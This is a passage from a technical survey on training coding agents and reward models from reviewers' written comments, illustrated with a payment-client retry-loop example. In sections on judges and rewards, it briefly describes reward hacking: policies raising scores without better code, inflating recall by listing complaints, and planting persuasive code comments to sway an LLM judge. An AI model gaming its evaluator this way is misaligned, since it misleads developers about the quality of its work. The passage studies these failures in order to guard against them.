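The critic had information that the students lacked, which on τ²-Bench included the correct sequence of actions, the grading criteria and the simulated customer's hidden instructions. When the critic lacked this information, average success for the three smaller students fell by 7.5 points. The loss was 12.4 points for the weakest student and 2.6 for Nemotron. For the two small Gemma students, CAFT with an uninformed critic did worse than action distillation with an informed one. Detailed instructions on what counts as a mistake mattered less.

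CAFT raised Gemma 4 31B's success by 4.3 points on τ²-Bench and 7.9 on WebShop even when the model was both student and critic. The critic therefore doesn't have to be stronger than the student, at least if it has the answers.

The critic probably needs additional information in code review too, because a model that reads only the patch lacks what a human reviewer knows about the project. Keeping the rejected code in the input should also work there, since review histories contain the patch, the comment and the revision in the right order.

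The size of the gains is less likely to carry over. A corrected action in WebShop is one search or click, but a code revision may be a whole function that already reveals a lot about what was wrong, so the critique might add less. CAFT's critiques are also all single first-person sentences, while human review comments vary in form and are sometimes wrong.

We can also learn little from the experiments about comments on design. The τ²-Bench critic had instructions to flag only mistakes that affect the graded outcome and pass harmless variations. Under that rule, it would approve the payment client's retry loop, so CAFT would reinforce the loop, as OPRD would. A version of CAFT for code review would need critics that object to design problems in working code.

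Training on comments would need to avoid those that depend on facts the agent cannot see. OPRD handled this problem by filtering reminders. Zeng and colleagues instructed the WebShop critic to justify each criticism using the customer's request and the current page. A similar rule for code might allow a comment to name only functions in files the agent had opened.

### Judging solutions

*Critique-Coder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) added critique tasks to reinforcement learning for programming. The policy receives a problem and another model's candidate solution, and writes a critique that ends in a verdict of true or false. The critique has no target text, and training uses GRPO with a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the test results and 0 otherwise. A solution counts as correct if it passes more than 80 per cent of its tests, which allows for tests that time out but also lets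 some faulty programs count as correct.

In the main experiments, a fifth of the tasks were critique tasks. The rest were ordinary programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests passed. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on LiveCodeBench and the average over all the coding benchmarks.

| Training | 4B: LiveCodeBench | 4B: average | 8B: LiveCodeBench | 8B: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
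| None (Qwen3) | 54.2 | 44.8 | 57.5 | 48.0 |
| Programming tasks only | 56.6 | 45.7 | 59.6 | 49.8 |
| One fifth critique tasks | 59.0 | 47.2 | 60.8 | 51.5 |

The critique tasks replaced programming tasks, so the modest improvement of 1.5 to 1.7 points in the averages did not come from extra training examples. Ruan and colleagues also used LiveCodeBench to choose which version of each model to keep, which makes the scores on that benchmark somewhat optimistic. But on every other coding benchmark, the models trained on the mixture also matched or beat those trained only on programming.

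This reward does not depend on the reasons in the critique, so a critique that rejects a faulty program for the wrong reason gets the same reward as one that finds the bug. This may help explain a result on choosing among finished answers. Ruan and colleagues had the trained 4B model write ten solutions to each LiveCodeBench problem and 64 critiques of each solution, then picked the solution with the most favourable verdicts, but accuracy did not improve. They conclude that critique training instead helps the model reason before it finishes an answer, and the trained models did write longer reasoning on LiveCodeBench.

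RLTF-FM's more successful self-critiques came from a model that had learned to predict a larger model's written reasons. That model also used its critiques to revise answers rather than to choose among them, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much the reasons helped.

### Writing code to fit a comment

A fourth approach puts the feedback in the input and the response that received it in the target. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, call the resulting model a *feedback-conditional policy*. The model trains on both good and bad responses, with the feedback for each placed before the task. After training, a user places favourable feedback in the same position, and the policy writes a response that would deserve it.

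Bayes' rule gives the distribution that this training aims for:

```
π( c | x, f )  =  π_ref( c | x ) · p( f | x, c )
                  ─────────────────────────────────────
                  Σ_c'  π_ref( c' | x ) · p( f | x, c' )
```

Here π_ref is the policy before training, and *p*(*f* | *x*, *c*) is the probability that a reviewer would write feedback *f* about code *c*. Suppose π_ref calls the backoff helper in 1 per cent of its patches, and a reviewer writes "Reuses the shared helper" on 90 per cent of those patches and, by mistake, on 1 per cent of the others. If the prompt contains that sentence, the share of patches that call the helper rises to 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0099), or about 48 per cent.

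Under the formula, a response that the original policy never writes keeps a probability of zero. Luo, Liu and colleagues expect real models to overcome this limit by combining lessons from separate pieces of feedback, much as image generators can draw combinations of objects that never appeared together in training.

In a second stage of training, the policy generates new responses with favourable feedback in its prompt. A critic writes feedback on each response, and training pairs the response with the critic's feedback instead of the prompt's. For example, if the prompt contains praise for using a helper function but the policy writes a loop, training pairs the loop with the critic's complaint.

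The experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems in mathematics and general reasoning, with feedback from GPT-5-nano. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model's average accuracy was 27.0 per cent before training, 28.8 after the first stage and 38.7 after the second. GRPO, using scores from the same feedback, reached 38.4. The feedback-conditional policy therefore performed about as well as the model trained on scores.

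The model learned what the feedback meant. On MATH500, it solved 68.5 per cent of problems when the prompt contained praise and 17.1 per cent when it contained harsh criticism. This sensitivity also destabilised training, because praise for concise answers made the model's answers shorter each round until the researchers removed comments about length.

Inaccurate feedback is another risk. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models trained with critiques in their input may learn to follow them even when the critiques are wrong. A feedback-conditional policy would be harmed by comments that misdescribe patches. If reviewers often praised code reuse in patches that didn't reuse code, asking the model for reuse would have little effect.

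### Four lessons from one comment

The four methods would teach quite different things about the payment client.

| Method | Input | Target or reward | Lesson about the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLTF-FM | Task and patch with the loop | The reviewer's comment | A loop like this draws a complaint that names `retry_with_backoff` |
| CAFT | Task, patch with the loop, and a flag | The critique, then the revision | Why the loop is wrong and how to call the helper |
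| Critique-Coder | Task and patch with the loop | Reward for a verdict that matches the tests | The loop is acceptable |
| Feedback-conditional policy | Task and the comment | The patch that received the comment | Loops go with complaints about duplication |

Critique-Coder rewards a critique when its verdict matches the test results. The loop passes its tests, so a critique that rejected the patch for duplicating the helper would get no reward, and training would make such objections less likely. Developers could take the correct verdict from the reviewer's decision instead of the tests. Training would then reward the model for rejecting the loop, but the model would get the full reward even if it rejected the loop for some reason other than the duplication.

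The feedback-conditional policy would learn to avoid the loop only if its training data also included the revised code, paired with a remark such as "Good, this reuses the shared helper". Reviewers have little reason to write such remarks once the author has done what they asked, and an approval with no explanation would not show that the helper was the reason for it. A model could write the missing remarks, provided someone checked them against the code.

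RLTF-FM can use the comment without a revision, although its full algorithm also has the policy generate one. It never trains the policy directly on code that calls the helper, so it can affect the next patch only through the shared representation or an extra round of self-critique. CAFT comes closest to using the whole review thread, because its target contains both the reason and the new code.

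### Sounding like a reviewer

A model trained on critiques may get better at criticism without writing better code. Luo, Liu and colleagues saw an extreme case when they trained their Qwen model only to predict GPT-5-nano's feedback from a problem and a response. Its average accuracy in mathematics fell from 27.0 to 9.1 per cent. They attribute the drop to the feedback being short and general, and note that the same method can work with detailed critiques.

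Too little practice at the task itself may be part of the cause. When Ruan and colleagues trained the 4B model on critique tasks alone, it averaged 44.5, slightly below its score before any training. Zeng and colleagues found that leaving out the approved turns lowered Nemotron's success on τ²-Bench from 60.3 to 53.2 per cent, still above the untrained model's 47.8. Developers who train on review comments should therefore probably keep ordinary coding tasks in the mixture.

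Neither the critiques' scores nor the model's style would reveal the problem. Ruan and colleagues report that their trained model put many more explanatory comments in its code. They count this as a sign of quality, but a retry loop can be thoroughly commented and still duplicate existing code.

To detect this, a developer could measure the quality of the model's first attempts at new tasks, with no comment, flag or request for a critique in the prompt. In the payment example, the developer could give the agent new tasks in code bases that already contain a suitable helper and count how often its patches call that helper. The developer could also ask the same model to review patches that duplicate a helper. If it catches more duplicates after training but writes just as many, it has learned only to review. Comparing the model with a second copy trained on comments shuffled between patches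 would show how much of any improvement depends on the comments' content.

Zeng and colleagues also had the critic check the trained agents' actions and replace any it judged mistaken. It made fewer corrections than it had for the untrained agents. For Nemotron on WebShop, the average fell from 5.99 corrections per task to 2.66, so CAFT had changed what the agent did as well as what it could explain. But with the critic's help, the untrained Nemotron completed 81 per cent of the tasks and the trained one only 75 per cent, which suggests that the critic missed a larger share of the trained agent's remaining mistakes. Someone other than the critic that supplied the training data therefore has to judge a coding model's patches, because a drop in that critic's corrections is not enough to show that the patches have improved.

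## Reward models that read review comments

A review comment is about one patch, but a reward model has to score many others. After the comment on the payment client's retry loop, the policy's next eight patches might include differently written loops, a call to the helper that still has `timeout=30`, a call with the wrong arguments, and a patch that adds an external retry library.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) suggested translating people's remarks into the reward model's training format so that users could give feedback more efficiently. Language models can now do much of that translation. A model can check whether a revision addressed a comment, score patches against a rubric made from comments, learn to write its own critiques, or attach rewards to the passages a critique mentions. But the main experiments so far have not trained a coding model with rewards derived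 from code reviewers' comments.

### Checking whether a revision addresses the comment

The simplest judge decides whether a revision deals with the comment, as in Scheurer and colleagues' work on summaries. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) built one to measure how useful 16 AI review tools were on GitHub. A language model first decides whether a comment is valid, and then whether later changes addressed it. They report high accuracy compared with human labels. They did not use the verdicts as rewards, but a developer could. The validity check would then be essential, because without it the policy would be rewarded for following mistaken comments.

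This kind of judge suits a refiner because every revision answers a comment the judge can read. The judge also needs the original code to identify which loop the reviewer meant. As with the combined filter for ILF, the revision must pass the original tests; otherwise, deleting the retry code would count as a fix.

The judge is less useful for first attempts. Suppose a new patch calls the helper and reads the timeout from the configuration, but catches every exception, so that a declined card looks like a successful charge. The patch still gets full marks because it meets both of the reviewer's requests. And a question about the payment loop doesn't apply to the refund client.

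The *Code Review Agent Benchmark* turns human comments into tests. It checked them by giving a coding agent the patch and the human comment, but not the test, and then running the test on the agent's revision. The same check would also work for judges. If capable agents follow a comment and a judge still rejects their revisions, the judge probably requires something the reviewer didn't ask for.

### Turning comments into a rubric

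A rubric restates the comment as criteria that any patch for the task can meet or fail, alongside criteria for the rest of the task. The score is the weighted share of criteria that the patch meets:

```
S  =  ( w_1·s_1 + ... + w_n·s_n ) / ( w_1 + ... + w_n )
```

Here *s*ᵢ is 1 if the patch meets criterion *i* and 0 otherwise, and *w*ᵢ is the criterion's weight. The next table scores two patches for the payment client, with weights of 3 for essential criteria, 2 for important ones and 1 for the rest. The middle two criteria come from the review comment.

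| Criterion | Weight | Agent's original loop | Call to the helper with `timeout=30` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries the charge when the connection drops | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses the retry code in `common/backoff.py` | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Reads the timeout from the configuration | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves unrelated code alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score | | 4/8 = 0.50 | 6/8 = 0.75 |

Both patches pass the original tests, so they would get the same binary reward. The second patch scores higher on the rubric, even though its author never saw the comment.

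A weighted sum also lets good design make up for broken code. A patch might call the helper and read the configured timeout but pass the wrong exception type, so it never retries. It would meet every criterion except the first and score 5/8 (about 0.63), more than the working loop. Developers can prevent this by giving 0 to any patch that fails the tests.

In the earlier group of eight rollouts, five loops and one call to the helper passed. If the call still has the fixed timeout and failures score 0, the average score is about 0.41, so GRPO gives the helper call an advantage of +0.34 and each loop +0.09. Training still reinforces the loops, though much less than before. Their advantage becomes negative only when the group's average rises above their score of 0.5.

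The wording of a criterion determines how widely it applies. "Removes the duplicate loop" fits only the original patch, since a patch that never had a loop has nothing to remove. "Uses the retry code in `common/backoff.py`" works for any patch to the payment client. "Reuses existing helpers" would also apply to the refund client and most other tasks, but the judge would need access to the repository to find out which helpers exist, because the criterion doesn't name one.

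A language model could write the criteria from review comments. *A Note on Code Quality Score* (2025) contains a prompt for a similar task. The model reads a code change, an automated review of it and a developer's reaction to the review. It then rates the quality of the reaction from 0 to 5 and rewrites the reaction as a one-sentence critique for training a judge of reviews. Applied to review comments, the rating could be used to remove vague ones and the rewriting to condense the rest into criteria.

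### Rubrics written from the repository

The best-tested rubrics for patches come from models that explore the code base without using review comments. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 inspected each repository and wrote weighted criteria. These covered the scope of the edits, the requirements of the issue, the integrity of the code base (for example, no weakened tests) and runtime behaviour. GPT-5 then scored patches against the criteria without running the code.

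They used the scores to choose one of 16 patches for each task in SWE-bench Verified. With patches from Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, the chosen patch solved the task 54.2 per cent of the time, compared with 39.6 per cent for a random choice. Choosing with a judge that rated patches without a rubric reached 50.2 per cent, and choosing with tests written by a model reached 49.0 per cent.

Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, adapted the method to measure patches instead of choosing among them. Their procedure tries to keep the known solution out of the criteria. An agent explores the repository as it stood before the fix, without the version history, and learns only how many lines the human fix changed. That number, *L*, sets the approximate number of criteria:

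```
N  =  min( 60, round( 8 + L/12 ) )
```

The fixes in SWE-bench Verified are small, and the median rubric has ten criteria. A second model reads the issue, the patch and the criteria without their weights, and marks each criterion as met or unmet. Writing a rubric costs about 25 cents, and scoring a patch costs about half a cent.

Gerek and colleagues used the rubric to score 7,291 patches from 15 coding systems. For a randomly chosen passing patch and failing patch from the same task, the rubric gave the passing patch the higher score about 83 per cent of the time, averaged over the 400 tasks with both kinds of patch. It scored every passing patch above every failing one on 27 per cent of these tasks, and did no better than chance on 9 per cent.

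Some of the disagreements favour the rubric. One patch to the Django web framework passed its tests but left sort fields that a programmer had explicitly requested out of a database query's grouping. The rubric had a criterion for this, and the judge marked it unmet. In other disagreements, the score was plainly wrong. A patch to an astronomy library scored 0.943 although it contained a malformed line that prevented the code from loading.

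The scores also depend on which rubric the agent writes. When the judge scored the same patch five times against the same rubric, the standard deviation averaged 0.02. With a newly written rubric each time, it was about four times as large. GRPO compares a group of patches for the same task, so training should use one rubric for the whole group.

Review comments could supply criteria that this procedure misses. An agent exploring the payment repository might well find `retry_with_backoff`, but it would have trouble learning that operations staff change timeouts between releases. Gerek and colleagues tell the agent to avoid prescribing an implementation unless the issue requires it. The payment issue asks only for retries, so a cautious agent might leave out the criterion that the code use the helper. The reviewer's comment is evidence that the maintainers require the helper.

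### From choosing patches to training a policy

A rubric that picks good patches may still be a poor reward. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, found that two scoring models could be almost equally good at selecting an agent's best attempt but produce very different results in reinforcement learning. Selection depends only on which attempt scores highest, whereas GRPO uses the scores of all the attempts in a group. So the encouraging results for repository rubrics don't show that training on their scores would work.

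Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, did use a rubric for training, although for choosing training data and not as a reward in reinforcement learning. They wrote four general criteria with equal weight. The agent should follow a sensible workflow, gather useful information, plan with what it has learned, and avoid careless errors. (*SWE-TRACE*, by contrast, has a model write separate criteria for the agent's steps on each issue.) The procedure builds a run one action at a time:

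1. The agent proposes several possible actions.
2. A judge reads the task, the run so far and the correct patch, and scores each action from 0 to 4 on every criterion.
3. The agent carries out the action with the highest total.
4. When the run ends, it enters the training set only if the code passes the tests.

Supervised fine-tuning on 500 such runs raised a 36-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 28.0 per cent to 39.3 per cent with three candidate actions per step, and to 42.6 per cent with five. Fine-tuning on 500 runs chosen by tests alone raised it to 36.6 per cent. The model trained with five candidates also made fewer avoidable errors, such as trying to open files that don't exist, and took 32.0 turns per task instead of 35.2.

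Each accuracy figure has a standard error of about two points, so the gain with five candidates is probably real, while the gain with three is less certain. The main results don't separate the effect of the criteria from that of the correct patch, which the judge also had. With the patch and no rubric, a judge might have chosen many of the same actions.

The rubric helped even when the judge was a weaker programmer than the agent. In a second experiment, the agent initially solved 48.0 per cent of the tasks and the judge solved 43 per cent. Training on runs chosen with the rubric raised the agent's score to 50.6 per cent, compared with 46.8 per cent for runs chosen by tests alone.

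These criteria concern working habits, so they apply to any task, but none is specific to a project. A developer could look for similar habits in a large collection of review comments. For example, if reviewers often point out existing helpers, the earlier rule about searching for a helper first could become a criterion.

### Judges that give the right verdict for the wrong reason

A *generative reward model* writes a critique before it gives a score or picks the better of two outputs. It can judge patches that no reviewer has seen, because it writes a new critique for each one. Developers usually train these models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for picking the output that people preferred.

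That reward is easy to earn by luck, since a random choice is right half the time. A model might choose the revised payment client because it is shorter, and get the same reward as a model that detected the duplicate helper. The first model would later also choose a short hand-written loop over a longer but correct call.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often models reach a correct verdict with a flawed critique on HelpSteer3, a collection of paired responses with human preferences and critiques. They counted a model's critique as sound if it was similar enough to the human one. By this measure, the rate was 26 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Current models may do better. The mismatch was rare in mathematics, because a wrong argument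 seldom leads to the right number.

Their remedy is to reward the critique as well as the verdict. A language model extracts the main points of the human critique and of the reward model's critique, leaving out quibbles, and counts the matches. Precision *P* is the share of the reward model's points that match, and recall *R* is the share of the human's points that it found:

```
F1  =  2·P·R / ( P + R )

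reward  =   −1       if the output has the wrong format
             0       if the verdict is wrong
             1       if the verdict is right and F1 ≤ 0.5
             1 + λ   if the verdict is right and F1 > 0.5
```

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. The payment reviewer made two main points, about the duplicate helper and the fixed timeout. If the reward model lists only the helper, *P* is 1, *R* is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67, so it gets the bonus. If it also lists the variable names and the missing type hints, *P* falls to a third and F1 to 0.4, and it gets no bonus. Wang and colleagues decided against using recall alone because it tended to cause reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the job better. A model can raise its recall by listing more complaints.

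The human critiques make it much easier to recognise bad reasoning. In a small sample of 49 hand-labelled examples, GPT-5-mini correctly judged whether a critique was sound 49 per cent of the time when asked directly, and 86 per cent of the time when it compared the critique's main points with those of a human critique. Two small reward models trained with the bonus also chose the better response more reliably than models trained on verdicts alone, with a steady advantage after about 70 training steps.

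Human critiques are expensive, so Wang and colleagues trained another model, MetaRM, to predict the whole reward from the task, the two responses and the reward model's critique. MetaRM learns from the examples with human critiques and then scores critiques on examples that have only a preference label. It has to keep learning because the reward model's critiques change during training. This performed comparably to training with human critiques on all the data.

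The method fits review histories quite well. The code before and after a comment forms a pair, the revision is usually the better version, and the comment is the human critique. The reward model would learn to find duplicated helpers from the payment comment, and could then look for them in the refund client if it had access to the code base. However, HelpSteer3 is not a collection of code reviews, and real review comments often mention one problem and leave out others. A reward model that found a second, genuine fault would lose precision because the human comment didn't mention it.

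### Text2Grad: rewards for parts of the code

The judges described so far give a whole patch one score or choose between whole outputs. *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a critique to assign rewards to passages within an output.

GPT-4o first reasons about a response, writes a critique, and quotes the good and poor passages that the critique supports. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then learns to produce both the critique and the quotations. During reinforcement learning, this reward model reads each new output, and the training program converts its quotations into a reward for every token:

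```
δ_t  =  +1  if token t is in a good passage
        −1  if token t is in a poor passage
         0  otherwise

basic gradient  =  Σ_t  δ_t · ∇ log π_θ( y_t | x, y_<t )
```

The full method feeds these rewards into Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO that uses a second network to predict future reward. It also penalises the policy for moving too far from its starting point.

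On the payment patch, Text2Grad would give −1 to the retry loop and `timeout=30`, and 0 or +1 to `json=order`. The update therefore keeps where the reviewer objected but loses the suggested fix, because `retry_with_backoff` isn't in the patch and none of its tokens can get a reward. Unlike SDPO, Text2Grad can reinforce the helper only after the policy has tried it by chance. Text2Grad also has trouble with comments about missing code. If a reviewer asks for a log message when a charge finally fails, the patch has no passage to mark.

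Wang and colleagues tested Text2Grad on short Python problems with an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy. The table gives the percentage solved on the first attempt.

| Training | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 55.0 | 61.1 |
| PPO with scalar rewards | 61.0 | 55.8 | 62.5 |
| ILF | 60.4 | 57.1 | 62.3 |
| Text2Grad, no reasoning before labels | 57.3 | 53.4 | 59.2 |
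| Text2Grad | 61.6 | 61.6 | 66.1 |

Text2Grad beat PPO by 3.6 points on average. Most of that gain came from the two versions of MBPP, the set of beginners' exercises used in the ILF experiments. On HumanEval+, the paper's text gives a gain of 3.6 points over PPO, but its table shows 0.6. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral policy averaged 45.3 per cent with Text2Grad and 42.4 with PPO, so the benefit isn't limited to one model.

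When GPT-4o marked passages without first reasoning and writing a critique, the trained policy did worse than the untrained one. Wang and colleagues conclude that the written explanation is essential. The explanation may help mainly by making the labels more accurate. Of the tokens that the reward model marked as poor in code, 84 per cent matched GPT-4o's labels with the explanation and 75 per cent without it. Accuracy matters here because marking good code as poor trains the policy to avoid it.

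None of these results involve design. The problems call for short, self-contained programs, and GPT-4o judged whether they were correct.

### Lessons from training reviewers

*Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoRAL, which trains a model to write review comments, not code, using one of two alternative rewards. The first measures how close a generated comment is in meaning to the human comment on the same patch. For the second, a refiner revises the patch according to the generated comment, and the reward depends on how closely the result matches the patch author's actual revision.

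One of their example comments calls a function unnecessarily complex and badly written, which is accurate but doesn't tell a refiner what to change. A developer could use the same measure to filter review comments before turning them into criteria. If a comment brings the refiner no closer to the real revision than no comment would, it is probably too vague, or the refiner lacks some context. However, the measure favours comments that dictate the code. "Call `retry_with_backoff`" would score about as well as the full payment comment, although it leaves out both reasons.

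*Sphinx* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a reviewer model for covering the items on a checklist. A language model writes its own solution to a past pull request and compares it with the merged code. The differences are the basis for both the model-written review comments and the checklist. This produces plenty of training data without human reviewers, but it treats the merged code as the standard. If the model's solution was a sound alternative, the checklist may list faults that the solution doesn't have.

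A long review is likely to cover more of a checklist than a short one, so Zhang and colleagues reduce the reward when a review is much longer than the reference. The penalty grows with the square of the excess length, up to a limit. Their benchmark includes 50 faultless changes for every 450 faulty ones, and the right response to a faultless change is "No comment". A judge of coding agents needs such cases too, or it may learn to find something wrong with every patch.

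### How the designs fail

The designs need different data and lose different parts of a comment.

| Design | What it needs | What it loses from the comment | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge of revisions | The comment and the code before and after | The general rule | Full marks for a revision with a new fault |
| Rubric | Criteria for each task, or general ones | Usually the reason | Rejects a valid alternative |
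| Generative reward model | Many comments, each with two versions of the code | Facts about the project that it cannot look up | Right verdict for a wrong reason |
| Text2Grad | Critiques linked to passages of code | The remedy and the reason | Cannot mark missing code |

Even capable models often write criteria that are too specific. Raghavendra and colleagues examined patches that passed the tests but had low rubric scores. GPT-5 classed 54 per cent of the failed criteria as useful, often because they identified a missed root cause or an untested edge case, and the other 46 per cent as redundant, mistaken or too prescriptive. Gerek and colleagues specifically instructed their agent to allow for alternative fixes. Their rubrics still scored the passing patch above the failing one more often when the passing patch resembled the human fix (87 per cent of pairs) than when it was written differently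 (76 per cent).

Criteria taken from review comments may be especially likely to reject valid patches, because reviewers often name one particular fix. For example, a criterion that requires a direct call to `retry_with_backoff` would reject a patch that uses an existing retry decorator. A developer can check for this by collecting several patches that maintainers have accepted for the same task and rewriting any criterion that rejects one of them. Review histories seldom contain a second accepted solution, so someone may have to write one.

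Judges also make mistakes on well-written criteria. Twelve of fourteen systems made the same effective change to a default file permission in Django. Among the four patches that contained nothing else, three scored 0.76 and one scored 0.24. GRPO would favor those three patches over the fourth, even though all four have the same effect.

Length and presentation can also affect the verdict. Gerek and colleagues cite earlier findings that language-model judges favour longer answers and can change a correct verdict on a function after a rewrite that preserves its behaviour. A policy trained against such a judge can learn to score higher without improving the code. Because an agent's account of its reasoning can sway a judge, Raghavendra and colleagues gave their judge only the task, the rubric and the final patch. The patch can still contain persuasive text, such as a code comment stating that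 a hand-written loop follows the project's shared retry policy. Removing code comments before scoring would prevent this, but the judge could then no longer assess the documentation.

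## Whether written feedback needs fewer samples than a scalar reward

Several papers on training with critiques claim better sample efficiency, usually meaning that the policy reaches a given score after fewer rollouts. A developer may care more about the cost of reviewers or processor time. The experiments behind the claim used critiques written by models or messages from test runs, and an October 2026 replication casts doubt on one of the main results for code.

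### Rollouts, comments, hours and computing

A hypothetical budget shows how much the comparison depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose three ways of training a coding agent each raise its success rate on new tasks from 40 to 50 per cent. A rollout costs 10 cents of computing, a model's critique costs 40 cents, and a human reviewer's comment costs $10 (ten minutes at $60 an hour).

| | GRPO with test results | Critiques by a model | Comments by people |
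|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 16,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Comments | 0 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Reviewer hours | 0 | 0 | 167 |
| Computing cost | $1,600 | $2,000 | $100 |
| Total cost | $1,600 | $2,000 | $10,100 |

Human comments need far fewer rollouts and far less computing than the other two methods, but they take far more reviewer hours and cost much more in total. Model critiques need a quarter of GRPO's rollouts but still cost more than GRPO. If each rollout cost $1, as it might for a long agent run with a slow test suite, the totals would be $16,000 for GRPO, $5,600 for model critiques and $11,000 for human comments, making GRPO the most expensive method instead of the cheapest.

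Comments already in a project's review history cost no new reviewer time, but they don't cover the policy's latest attempts.

Writing a comment also takes an annotator longer than choosing between two outputs. In the summarization experiments behind ILF, an annotator could write about 20 comments in an hour or choose between two summaries 58 times. A comment therefore had to teach the model about three times as much as a choice to justify the extra time.

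Papers also tend to report the score after a fixed amount of training, which does not show how much data each method needed to reach the same score. The two measures can rank the methods differently if one method learns quickly and levels off while the other keeps improving.

### The one-bit argument

A binary reward carries at most one bit per rollout, and less if the policy nearly always fails. The table gives the average information per rollout and the share of groups of eight rollouts in which all eight get the same reward, in which case GRPO gets no learning signal.

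| Success rate | Bits per rollout | Groups of eight with no signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 92% |
| 5% | 0.29 | 66% |
| 20% | 0.72 | 17% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.8% |

At a success rate of 5 per cent, about two thirds of the groups contain only failures. A critic could still give useful feedback on each of those attempts.

Song and colleagues estimate that reward-only training needs on the order of 1/ε rollouts, where ε is the success rate. They base this on the signal-to-noise ratio of one rollout's estimate of any part of the update, which is at most proportional to √ε. Averaging *n* rollouts improves the ratio by a factor of √*n*, so at a success rate of 5 per cent, the signal rises above the noise only after about 20 rollouts.

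The argument for written feedback is strongest for hard tasks with an all-or-nothing grader, and developers can often avoid that combination. They can choose tasks that the policy solves about half the time, so that fewer than one group in a hundred is wasted. They can also reward the share of tests passed, which distinguishes a nearly correct program from a badly wrong one.

Counting bits also doesn't account for what the information is about. A policy could learn everything in the comment on the payment client and still write no better code elsewhere.

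### When feedback provably makes a problem easier

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) replaces the count of bits with a measure of how much the learner can infer about rewards from the feedback. In the paper's model, a learner repeatedly chooses an action, such as a patch to submit, and reads feedback on it. Every action has a reward between 0 and 1, which the learner never sees. The learner tries to keep its *regret* low, which is the total reward it loses by not taking the best action every time.

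The learner reasons about hypotheses, which are written descriptions of the problem complete enough to determine the reward and feedback for every action. One hypothesis about the payment client might be that the project has a shared retry helper and reviewers reject copies of it. Another might be that no helper exists and any working loop is acceptable. The reviewer's comment rules out the second hypothesis because it implies that a helper exists.

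The theory assumes that the true hypothesis is among those the learner considers, and that the learner can work out any action's reward under a given hypothesis. It also assumes that the learner has a *hypothesis verifier*, a function that returns zero if a piece of feedback fits a hypothesis and a penalty of up to one if it doesn't. The feedback must also be unbiased, meaning that on average no other hypothesis fits it better than the true one. This allows for occasional random mistakes by a reviewer, but a reviewer who regularly objects to good code could violate the assumption.

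The measure of difficulty is the *transfer eluder dimension*. It depends on whether feedback on earlier actions settles the reward of the next one:

```
action a depends on a_1, ..., a_n  if, for every pair of hypotheses η and η',

    Σ_i ( average penalty of η on the feedback that η' gives to a_i
          − lowest possible average penalty )   ≤  ε²

implies

    | reward of a under η  −  reward of a under η' |   ≤  ε
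```

An action *a* is dependent on the earlier actions if any two hypotheses that are hard to tell apart from the feedback so far also nearly agree about the reward of *a*. Otherwise, *a* is independent of them. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every action is independent of those before it, for some tolerance of at least ε. When the dimension is small, a few comments are enough to determine the rewards of all the remaining actions.

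Xu and colleagues also give an algorithm, HELiX, that discards hypotheses that the feedback contradicts. If one action is best under every remaining hypothesis, HELiX takes it. Otherwise, it tries the action with the highest reward under any of them. Its regret over *T* rounds grows no faster than *T*^(3/4) times the square root of the dimension, apart from logarithmic factors and a term for the size of the hypothesis space. Dividing the dimension by 100 therefore divides this bound by 10.

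The main example is a solution with *L* steps and *S* options for each step. The reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. The last column gives the formulas' values for *L* = 4 and *S* = 10, ignoring constant factors.

| Feedback | Order of the dimension | Four steps, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | S^L | 10,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 40 |
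| The correct choice for the first wrong step | L | 4 |
| All the correct steps | 1 | 1 |

A review comment that only locates a fault resembles the second row, and one that names the right helper resembles the third. The advantage over the scalar reward grows exponentially with the number of steps.

However, the comparison depends heavily on the all-or-nothing reward. If the reward were the share of correct steps, the learner could change one step at a time and keep any change that raised the score, which would take at most 37 attempts in the example. A correction would still be better, but most of the exponential gap comes from a poor choice of scalar reward.

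Xu and colleagues also prove a more general result about *discriminative* feedback, meaning feedback on an action that helps tell two hypotheses apart whenever they predict different rewards for that action. By their measure, learning from such feedback is no harder than learning from rewards. Whether it takes fewer samples depends on what else the feedback contains.

Review comments alone may not meet the condition. A comment about a duplicated loop doesn't show whether the loop retries correctly, so it can't be used to tell a working patch from a broken one. Comments combined with test results would be more likely to meet the condition.

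If the feedback is random text, the dimension is infinite and the regret bound is useless. But learning can still be possible when the dimension is infinite. For example, the dimension is also infinite when the feedback names the best action and reveals nothing else about rewards, yet the learner can just take that action.

The theory concerns a learner that looks for the best action in one environment by reasoning about the feedback it receives. It does not cover updating a model's weights to improve its performance on new tasks. The experiments, on the games Battleship and Minesweeper, compare HELiX with simpler ways of prompting a model that reads the same feedback. They don't compare written feedback with scalar rewards.

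### Faster learning on contest problems

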